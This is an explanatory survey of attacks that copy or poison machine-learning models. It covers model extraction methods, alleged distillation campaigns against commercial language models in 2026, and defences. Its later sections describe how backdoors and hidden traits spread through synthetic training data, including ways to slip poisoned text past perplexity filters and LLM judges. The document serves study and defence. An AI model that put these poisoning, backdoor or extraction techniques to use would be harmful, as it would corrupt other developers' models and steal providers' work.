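Companies often sell access to a classifier or language model without releasing its parameters or training data. An outsider can still send it inputs and train another model on the outputs, but choosing the inputs is difficult. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible images, and nearly all of them look like noise. Attackers therefore generate inputs that reveal more about the target than random ones would.

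Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, distinguish two motives for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a copy that does the target's job well, while an attacker on reconnaissance wants one that makes the same mistakes as the target, to help plan other attacks on it. A copy can be highly accurate without sharing the target's mistakes. For example, two classifiers that each get 90% of inputs right may agree on only 80% if they fail on different ones.

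### Substitute models

The early work was reconnaissance. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the label that the target gives each input. Their method trains a substitute as follows:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten pictures of each handwritten digit.
2. Query the target for a label for each one.
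3. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
4. Make a new input from each existing one. If $F(x)_c$ is the substitute's score for the label $c$ that the target gave to $x$, the new input is $x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x F(x)_c$, which moves every pixel by $\lambda$ in the direction that raises this score.
5. Add the new inputs to the set and repeat from step 2.

The set doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. The new pictures lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, and the target's labels for them help correct the substitute's boundaries between classes. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

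They then computed adversarial examples on the substitute and sent them to the target. A neural network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, even though the substitutes in those two tests were simple logistic regressions. The team had created all three targets through its own accounts, so nobody else's system was at risk.

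Some defences of the time made the target's gradients unhelpful to an attacker. They did little against this attack, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradients. Adversarial training is harder to get round. In the ImageNet tests by Collins and colleagues, AutoAttack images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected an adversarially trained ResNet. However, the ordinary ResNet-50 had not learned from the target's answers, and a substitute that had might produce more effective attacks.

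A substitute can be good enough for preparing an attack and still be a poor copy of the target. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) used Papernot and colleagues' method of making new inputs to copy image classifiers, and the copies reached only 13% to 69% of the targets' accuracy. Papernot and colleagues had designed the method to find the target's decision boundaries with few queries, and were not aiming for accuracy.

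### A contest between generator and copy

Attackers can do better with real pictures that resemble the target's training data than with generated ones. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME) tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Queries from CIFAR-100, which was drawn from the same collection of photographs as CIFAR-10, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Pictures of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. But the most valuable models often have the training data that is hardest to match.

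MAZE and DFME need no real pictures. They train a generator $G$ and a copy $S$ against each other. The generator turns random numbers $z$ into an image, and both the target $V$ and the copy classify it. With $\mathcal{L}$ as a measure of how much the two answers differ, the objective is

$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(V(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The generator learns to produce images on which target and copy disagree, and the copy learns to agree with the target on those images. This resembles a GAN, but the images don't have to look real. Suppose the classes are cat and dog, and the generator has produced two images:

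| Image | Target's probabilities (cat, dog) | Copy's probabilities (cat, dog) | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Difference in raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.794 | 3.04 |

The copy has almost nothing left to learn from image A, so training pushes the generator towards images like B. The copy then trains on B with the target's output as the label, and its probability for "cat" rises from 0.30 towards 0.90. Once the two models' outputs on B match, training pushes the generator towards other images where they still differ.

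The last two columns measure disagreement in different ways. MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about 400 times smaller for A than for B. DFME uses the sum of the absolute differences between the models' raw class scores, which is only about 15 times smaller for A. The divergence therefore gives the generator very little gradient as the copy improves. On CIFAR-10, replacing it with the difference in raw scores raised the copy's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%. The attacker can recover approximate raw scores by taking the logarithms of the target's probabilities and subtracting the mean logarithm.

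### Estimating gradients from answers

To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how a change in the image would affect the disagreement. Part of that depends on the target, whose gradients are hidden. MAZE and DFME estimate them by making small changes to the image and querying the target again. For an image $x$ with $d$ values, DFME's estimate is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\;\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i,$$

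where each $u_i$ is a random direction and $\epsilon$ a small step. If the disagreement is 0.500 and a step of 0.001 along $u_1$ raises it to 0.502, the slope in that direction is 2, and the generator should move its image that way. If the disagreement falls, it should move the opposite way.

The generator has millions of parameters, too many to test this way. But a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the attacker estimates the gradient for the image, then computes exactly how the generator's parameters affect the image.

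DFME needs only very rough gradient estimates. It uses a single random direction per image, which reveals almost nothing about the true gradient except which way along that line increases the disagreement. When the researchers removed even that information by reversing the direction at random half the time, the copy's accuracy never exceeded 20%. Using more directions improves the estimates but leaves a smaller share of the queries for training the copy. With one direction, 71% of the queries went directly to training, and the copy reached 85% accuracy after about 10 million queries. With ten directions, the share was 31% and the copy needed 20 million queries to reach the same accuracy.

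### Copies whose accuracy swings

Kariyappa and colleagues report that MAZE's copies reached 91% to 99% of the target's accuracy on four image collections. With 100 real training examples as a starting point, the range was 97% to 100%, and the attack needed between 2 and 24 times fewer queries. Later teams could not reproduce the early results. The table shows CIFAR-10 experiments in which the target's accuracy was about 95.5%:

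| Attack | Run by | Queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | DFME's researchers | 20 million | 45.6% |
| DFME | DFME's researchers | 20 million | 88.1% |
| DFME | DFME's researchers | 30 million | 89.9% |
| DFME | Nguyen and colleagues | 30 million | 59.09% |
| DisGUIDE | Nguyen and colleagues | 10 million | 81.82% |
| MetaDFME | Nguyen and colleagues | 10 million | 85.24% |

DFME's researchers had to rebuild MAZE from its description because MAZE's developers declined to share the code. They also found signs that DFME is sensitive to its settings, and their query counts don't include the queries used to find good ones. Nguyen and colleagues point to input scaling as another possible cause. The generators produce pixel values between −1 and 1, and the published version of DisGUIDE rescaled the target's data to match. A real attacker would rarely know the target's input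 range, so Nguyen and colleagues did not rescale the data for any attack.

DisGUIDE, the strongest earlier method, needs only labels from the target and doesn't estimate gradients. It trains two copies and has the generator produce images on which they disagree. If the copies give an image different labels, at least one must differ from the target, so the image is worth a query.

However, the copy's accuracy swings during the attack. In one run, it was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real data has no test set for deciding when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the swings to the generator, which produces a different kind of image after every update, so the copies keep forgetting what they learned from earlier images.

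Their method, MetaDFME, makes the generator change more slowly. In each round, the attacker makes a temporary version of the generator and trains it for two steps to find images on which the copies disagree. The temporary version produces the queries. The main generator, with parameters $\theta_G$, then moves only part of the way towards the temporary one, $\hat\theta_G$:

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \epsilon\,(\hat\theta_G - \theta_G).$$

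With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, a parameter that is 2.0 in the main generator and 3.0 in the temporary one becomes 2.1 in the main generator. Over time, the main generator learns the features that stay useful from round to round. The copies also train again on earlier images and answers, as in DisGUIDE.

In the first quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack, before its generator had settled, MetaDFME was less steady than DisGUIDE. In the second quarter, MetaDFME's copies averaged 76.37% accuracy with a confidence interval of ±0.46 points, compared with 61.20% ± 2.01 for DisGUIDE. By the last quarter, the averages were only two points apart. On CIFAR-100, MetaDFME's final copy reached 56.42%, far below the target's 77.28%.

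Ten million queries is 200 times the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set. At an assumed price of $1 per thousand answers, they would cost $10,000, and the copy would be about ten points less accurate than a classifier anyone can train from public data. These attacks make economic sense only if the target's training data is hard to obtain and its answers are cheap.

### Generated photographs as queries

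Modern image generators can make queries that look like the target's real inputs. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) used such generators to copy classifiers that companies build by adapting a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA adds small matrices to some of the public model's layers and trains only those, so an attacker who starts from a public model has much less to learn.

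In the experiments, the attacker knows the names of the target's classes. GPT-4o mini writes varied descriptions of each class, covering the background, angle, lighting and style, and a fast version of Stable Diffusion turns them into pictures. The copy first trains on some of these pictures, labelled with the class named in the prompt, and then classifies new ones. If it predicts the class named in the prompt with at least 95% confidence, the attacker keeps that label without using a query. The attacker sends the target pictures only from the rest, starting with those where the copy's confidence is lowest.

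With 10,000 queries, the results were:

| Task | Target | Copy built on the same public model | Copy built on a different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.09% | 73.23% | 50.14% |
| Everyday objects | 94.47% | 89.30% | 65.01% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.52% | 82.61% | 65.07% |
| Dishes | 91.07% | 80.57% | 44.53% |
| Flowers | 98.66% | 87.46% | 61.16% |

Wang and colleagues report a top "attack success rate" of 96.60%, which is the copy's accuracy on indoor scenes divided by the target's (82.61/85.52), not how often an attack fools the target. Choosing queries by confidence didn't always help. With the same public model, querying generated pictures at random gave a better copy for birds (75.35%) and flowers (93.74%).

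Generated pictures mattered most when the attacker had to start from a different public model than the victim's. In that case, StolenLoRA beat all the attacks that used 3 million real photographs on every task. With the same public model, one of those attacks did slightly better than StolenLoRA on dishes, at 82.53%.

The drop from 10 million queries to 10,000 is possible largely because the attacker starts with a public model that recognises many objects and an image generator that can make fair likenesses of things such as dishes and flowers. To find out how much the target contributes, researchers could train a second copy in the same way on the same pictures, but with only the prompts as labels. The difference in accuracy between the two copies would be what the attacker gained from the queries.

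### The same method as a defence

Defenders may lack training data too. Someone who downloads a trained classifier usually gets its parameters but not the images it learned from, which leaves no data for adversarial training. DataFreeShield, a method from 2024, uses the classifier itself to generate a substitute training set, then runs adversarial training on that set. Because the defender has the whole model, they can compute the gradients that attackers using MAZE and DFME have to estimate. In the DataFreeShield experiments, real images from a similar domain were a poor replacement for the original data.

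The generated data still has to resemble the real inputs, or the model may lose much of its robustness on them, as happened with Gowal and colleagues' BigGAN images. A defender with no real images would also struggle to measure that loss.

### Language models as teachers

Copying a language model is simpler in principle, because its answers are already training data. A student model can learn to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. If the prompt is $q$ and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, the student with parameters $\theta$ minimises

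$$-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Training the student does not require the teacher's gradients. Each answer also carries far more information than a classifier's label. A choice among ten classes gives at most 3.3 bits, while an answer of 1,000 tokens gives the student 1,000 predictions to learn from. If the answer includes the teacher's reasoning steps, the student can learn the method as well as the result.

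Distillation is routine when a developer has the right to use the teacher model. Leading AI companies distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to a statement quoted in Computer Weekly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. The training step can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the teacher's owner allowed.

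### What governments and companies alleged in 2026

American companies made the first detailed accusations of the year. Anthropic's February report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together, the three had more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, according to the law and policy site Just Security, and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1%. Google reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

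In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, made broader claims in a joint advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory names the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

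The advisory lists the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly used and the skills they wanted, such as mathematics and software engineering, but it gives no logs or per-model counts that outsiders could use to check the claims. The agencies date DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. They could not have contributed to the original version of DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, though they might have helped with later updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt, so using it is hard to put in the same category as unauthorised access to a closed model.

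China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. It said that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, eSecurity Planet reports. Distillation is neutral and widely used, and the agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful, but this doesn't address the charge that the companies broke their terms of access.

At the end of the month, OpenAI reported a smaller campaign aimed at its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI banned accounts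 and fixed the flaw involved. The operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations.

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and says it's unclear whether the rest is connected. Its report gives no technical evidence for this, and the company told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply. In July, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

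Anthropic describes more of its reasoning. It matched IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts also had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. These are sensible grounds for linking accounts to each other and to a company, but outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's description of the evidence.

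Several organisations with access to different logs have made similar accusations, so large-scale unauthorised distillation probably took place. How much it helped is much less certain. Exchange counts don't show which answers were used in training or how much they improved the resulting models. A small set of good answers may be valuable late in training, so even DeepSeek's 1% could have mattered. The best evidence would come from training a model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies could do.

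### Copied skills and copied weaknesses

The accusations concern copied skills, but security also depends on whether a student inherits its teacher's weaknesses. If it does, an attacker could develop a jailbreak on the student in private and then use it on the teacher. Papernot and colleagues found that image attacks carried over from copy to target, but they had trained their copies on inputs chosen to trace the target's decision boundaries. There is much less reason to expect a student trained on answers about mathematics and programming to share its teacher's response to a jailbreak.

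StolenLoRA provides some evidence that copies diverge from the target outside the task they learned. Wang and colleagues trained a near-perfect copy on the target's own training data, but started from a different public model. The copy's answers were close to the target's on the original task but less close on unrelated web photographs. A copy may therefore get some of its weaknesses from the model it started from. Similarly, a thief who starts from the same public model as the target probably inherits some of the target's weaknesses without sending any queries.

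Copying a model's skills doesn't necessarily copy its safeguards. Filters around the teacher, such as Anthropic's classifiers, are separate models that stay with the provider. A student may learn to refuse harmful requests if the answers it trains on include refusals, but a developer who collects only programming answers will have few of them. Students can also acquire traits from a teacher's text that a reader wouldn't notice in it.

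Researchers could test whether training on a teacher's answers copies its weaknesses to the student. They would train several students from the same starting model, some on one teacher's answers and some on another's, then develop jailbreaks on each student and try them on both teachers. If weaknesses are copied, the jailbreaks should work better on the student's own teacher than on the other one.

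### Defences and their cost to honest users

A provider can watch for suspicious queries. Queries from data-free attacks tend to be noisier than real images, and Nguyen and colleagues describe a defence called MisGUIDE that looks for this difference. StolenLoRA's pictures would be harder to spot because they look like ordinary photographs. Prompts sent to distil a language model may also look normal individually. OpenAI's July figures average only four prompts per user, so a provider would have to find patterns across many accounts.

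The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, heavy use relative to the subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large company. An honest business with a backlog of documents could match all three. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are extracting data, and a monitor catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 10,000 honest accounts, more than 100 for every extracting account it caught, so a provider would need further evidence before banning anyone. The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity, which would reveal more extraction campaigns but could expose more information about ordinary customers.

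Rate limits have a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that providers could set limits based on MetaDFME, which produces a decent copy with 2 million queries, though they expect determined attackers to get around such limits. StolenLoRA needs only 10,000 queries, which a legitimate customer might send in a day.

Providers can also alter the answers. MisGUIDE returns misleading predictions when it detects an attack, and the agencies advise providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation. The change has to be subtle, or the extractor will notice and discard the answer. But an honest customer wrongly flagged as an attacker may not notice it either. A programmer might then put slightly wrong code into use, whereas a refusal would at least have told them to look elsewhere.

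Wang and colleagues tried a defence that alters answers without first identifying an attacker. They trained two LoRA adapters to do the same task while giving answers as different as possible, and the system picked one at random for each query. On bird species, the accuracy of an attack that relied on real photographs fell from 70.90% to 20.78%. The version of StolenLoRA that chooses its queries lost only 9.63%. The defence makes the service worse for all customers, because the same picture can get different answers when it is submitted again, and making the adapters differ more can make both less accurate.

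Providers can also reveal less in each answer. Returning only a label, without probabilities, blocks DFME's gradient estimates, but DisGUIDE and MetaDFME don't need them. For StolenLoRA with random queries, returning only labels lowered the copy's accuracy on bird species from 75.35% to 67.00% when the copy used the same public model. Honest users lose the scores that show when the classifier is unsure. Hiding a language model's reasoning has a similar drawback, since users can't check the steps that led to the final answer.

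Watermarks don't limit honest users in this way. The provider builds an unusual pattern of answers into the model, and a copy trained on the model's outputs may pick it up. The provider can then test a suspected copy for the pattern if it has enough access to that copy. The test can only detect theft after it has happened, and a watermark doesn't stop an attacker who keeps the copy private and uses it only to prepare other attacks.

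## Poisoned content that spreads through synthetic training data

If a developer trains a new model on a poisoned model's answers, with or without permission, those answers can carry the planted content into the new model's training data. This can happen even if the attacker never has access to that data.

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies how poisoned content can spread from one model to another through synthetic data. In the scenario it examines, one developer trains a language model on data that an attacker has partly poisoned. Another developer collects ordinary questions from public datasets, users or paid writers, has the poisoned model answer them, and trains a new model on the answers. The attacker does not control the questions.

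The experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, of which the attacker had poisoned 2% (at most 100). Liang and colleagues measured the success rate, which is how often a model shows the planted behaviour when tested for it, and the infection rate, which is the share of synthetic answers that contain the planted content.

### Why ordinary poisoning rarely spreads

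Ordinary poisoning changed the first model's behaviour, but the planted content rarely appeared in its synthetic answers. One backdoor made the model refuse all test requests that contained a trigger, yet only 0.02% of its synthetic answers carried the planted content. Across five backdoor methods and three goals, this infection rate ranged from 0% to 0.45%. Liang and colleagues summarise the rates for ordinary poisoning as below 0.1%, but some rates in their tables are higher, including 1.10% for one way of planting a false fact.

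The rates are low because few people ask about the planted topic. Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million queries in three public collections. In a general collection of 939,343 queries, 0.09% or 0.24% concerned the planted content, depending on the topic. In a safety training collection of 160,800 queries, the share was 0.23%, and in a reasoning collection of 3,201,061, it rounded to 0.00%.

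If $q$ is the share of queries about the planted topic, $r$ is how often the model produces the planted content when asked about the topic, and $b$ is how often it does so when asked about anything else, then

$$\text{infection rate} = q\,r + (1-q)\,b.$$

Ordinary poisoning raises $r$ and leaves $b$ close to zero. If $q$ is 0.09%, even a model that always produces the planted content when asked would put it in only about 845 of 939,343 answers. Poisoning 40% of the first model's training data instead of 2% wouldn't help the attacker much, because $r$ can't exceed 1 and the other developer's choice of questions determines $q$.

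This limit is not strict, because $b$ is not always zero. The 1.10% infection rate came from an experiment with the reasoning collection, where almost no queries concern the planted fact. The model must therefore have sometimes repeated it in answers to other questions.

### Planted text in ordinary answers

The Virus Infection Attack (VIA) removes this protection by raising $b$. It places the planted text inside ordinary answers in the first model's training data, so the model learns to produce that text when answering questions about other things. Ordinary poisoning instead adds separate examples about the planted topic.

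Liang and colleagues tried three kinds of planted sentence: a false value for the mathematical constant $e$, praise for one technology company, and an insult to a politician. They put the sentence in quotation marks in one version of VIA, and in another had a language model write linking text so that the sentence fit the text around it.

| Planted sentence | Infection rate, ordinary poisoning | VIA in quotation marks: success in first model / infection rate | VIA with linking text: success in first model / infection rate |
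|---|---|---|---|
| False value for $e$ | 0.22% | 100% / 57.48% | 100% / 14.48% |
| Praise for a company | 0.06% | 63.15% / 58.94% | 84.21% / 58.00% |
| Insult to a politician | 0.20% | 46.34% / 57.92% | 78.04% / 22.98% |

The infection rates are at least seven times the 2% of training examples that the attacker poisoned. But the rates count every answer that contains the planted sentence, even if the model then contradicts it. In one synthetic answer, the model gave the false value for $e$ and immediately explained that the number was really $\pi$. A second model trained on that answer might learn the correction too.

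With backdoors, VIA raised infection rates to between 22% and 67%, but it often made the backdoor less reliable in the first model. The backdoor that had made the model refuse all triggered requests now worked on only 58% of them. When Liang and colleagues applied VIA to only half of the poisoned examples, the backdoor again worked every time and the infection rate was 79%. They warn that this mixture doesn't guarantee a reliable backdoor in the second model.

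They report that VIA in general succeeded about as often on the second model as on the first. They also repeated the process for five generations, training each model on the previous one's answers. Ordinary poisoning succeeded far less often after the first generation, while VIA's success rate stayed stable and sometimes rose.

The tested defence uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text, and flags an answer if perplexity jumps partway through, as it may when an unrelated sentence appears. The filter caught 87.2% of poisoned examples when the planted sentence was in a random place, 45.6% when the attacker chose the place carefully, and 29.2% when the attacker also added linking text. It wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples in each case.

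Suppose a developer applies this filter to 5,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned with a carefully placed sentence and linking text. The filter would remove about 29 poisoned examples and 666 clean ones. The poisoned share would fall only from 2% to about 1.6%.

The synthetic answers may be easier to check than the original training data. If more than half of a model's answers on unrelated subjects contain one of a few fixed sentences, counting repeated sentences would reveal the problem. An attacker could avoid this by varying the wording or accepting a much lower infection rate. Liang and colleagues did not test counting repeated sentences as a defense.

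### When a few hundred examples are enough

A low infection rate offers less protection if an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples. In 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. The simple backdoor made the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

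The 845 answers in the example above are more than three times that number. But each of Souly and colleagues' documents contained both the trigger and the response to it. Ordinary questions rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so the answers to them don't teach the second model how to respond to it. Synthetic data therefore resists ordinary backdoors mainly because the trigger is missing, and the small number of infected answers may offer little protection by itself. VIA can supply the trigger, because its planted text can include a copy of the triggering question along with the response.

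### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can search for a planted sentence, but some traits spread through data that never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Give a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction that users don't see) to love a certain animal, such as owls.
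2. Ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher named cats 87% of the time. Students can also mention the animal when answering everyday requests, such as one for a short story. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments found similar effects when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

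Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters $\theta_0$, and a small amount of training changes the teacher's parameters by $\Delta_T$. On some input, such as a list of numbers, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ records how much each parameter affects the output. If the student takes one small gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

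$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the teacher moved in the direction that most quickly increases its preference for owls, the student's step also increases that preference or leaves it about the same.

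A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Its answer to a question about numbers is $a+b$, and its preference for owls is $b$. Both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $b$ to 1, which also changes its answer about numbers to 1. Training a student to give the same answer raises $a$ and $b$ equally, to 0.5 each. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training included no questions about them. If the student had a different base model, its answer about numbers might be $a-b$. The same training would then lower $b$ and give the student an aversion to owls.

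The proof assumes one small training step by the student and a teacher whose parameters have changed, so it doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the student takes many steps and the teacher has only a system prompt.

### What the student learns

Blank and colleagues explain the case of the prompted teacher. As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. They measured how the system prompt shifts these activations on average:

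$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $x$ is a question about numbers, $s_{\text{trait}}$ is the prompt to love an animal, and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is an ordinary prompt. The result is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, makes the model behave as though it had been given $s_{\text{trait}}$.

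Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote its lists, almost none of the trait passed to the student. They could also pass the trait on by adding the vector without any prompt. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

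The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, the more strongly a vector steered the untrained model, the more strongly the student tended to acquire the preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training had an effect.

This explanation also accounts for why transfer depends on a shared base model, because different models represent the same concept with different activations. Adding OLMo's own animal and emotion vectors to it made it worse at predicting the numbers that another model, Qwen, wrote after receiving the corresponding prompts. In the original work, training Qwen on GPT-4o's outputs produced almost no transfer. Feng and colleagues did find transfer of number-based traits between different base models, but it was weak.

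The signal does not seem to depend on exact sequences of numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced a teacher's lists with artificial ones that kept less of the original data. In small models with 160 million parameters, the artificial lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer, after subtracting the effect seen in controls. The signal may lie in how often certain numbers appear across the dataset, so a person who reads one list at a time has little chance of noticing anything unusual.

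### Training choices that strengthen or hide the effect

Researchers have disagreed about how easily subliminal learning occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent changes each can make, and transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. They concluded that LoRA caused the effect.

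Feng and colleagues point out that this comparison used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully trained student 3%. But with 500,000 different lists, transfer was strong at every rank they tested and in a fully trained student.

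Their explanation is that a student with few examples and many adjustable parameters can memorise the lists. When the training method allows only simple changes, or there are too many lists to memorise, adopting the teacher's preference may be the easier way to reproduce its numbers. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times had much less effect than adding new ones, as expected under this explanation. A developer who generates more data to improve performance may therefore also increase the transfer of hidden traits.

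Testing a model only under its default system prompt can easily miss a transferred trait. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on data from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. At the best rank, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of test answers under the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

The student may also acquire a related trait instead of the one under test. In Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment, students often named the wolverine, which the automatic check for the exact word didn't count properly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour often led the student to prefer a similar one. Testing only for the teacher's trait can therefore miss part of the effect.

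Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences. Feng and colleagues cite a more worrying October 2026 result by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that subliminal learning can also pass on learned skills and backdoors.

### Transfer between different models

Using a different base model for the student protects it from most number-based transfer, but not from a related attack that uses ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told teachers to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then removed every answer matching any of about 100 patterns related to the target. They also gave a language model a full explanation of the attack, had it judge each remaining answer three times, and discarded any answer in which it found favourable sentiment even once.

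The remaining answers look unremarkable, such as one saying that an API is a software intermediary. But students from different model families still acquired the preference for Reagan. After training on data from Google's Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 named him in 74% of answers about its favourite figure, and Qwen3 did so in 96%. Students trained on clean data never named him.

The preference probably spreads through small differences in wording. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of the target in the data that people and language models could often identify. British vocabulary is one possible clue. One party checklist, which a strict filter removed from the data favouring the UK, included "bin liners", and a paraphrasing model changed this to "trash bags". Such clues have much the same associations for any model trained on enough English, so the student doesn't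 need to share the teacher's base model.

Draganov and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the effect with steering vectors also suggests a different mechanism from number-based subliminal learning. Even though the steered teachers openly praised the target and nobody filtered their answers, the attack's success rate mostly stayed below 20%.

The table shows how often two OpenAI students named the target after each of three treatments of the data. The first, a control, removed 10% of the examples at random. In the second, a judge that knew the target and the attack method removed suspicious examples. In the third, another model paraphrased every answer.

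| Target | GPT-4.1: control / judge / paraphrase | GPT-4.1 mini: control / judge / paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% / 66% / 44% | 66% / 46% / 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% / 64% / 60% | 78% / 68% / 24% |
| Stalin | 33% / 22% / 8% | 59% / 55% / 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% / 56% / 44% | 36% / 32% / 52% |

Draganov and colleagues say that the judge and paraphrasing each reduced the rate only marginally. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing more than halved the rate in four of the eight cases. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Most of the paraphrased datasets still produced a strong preference.

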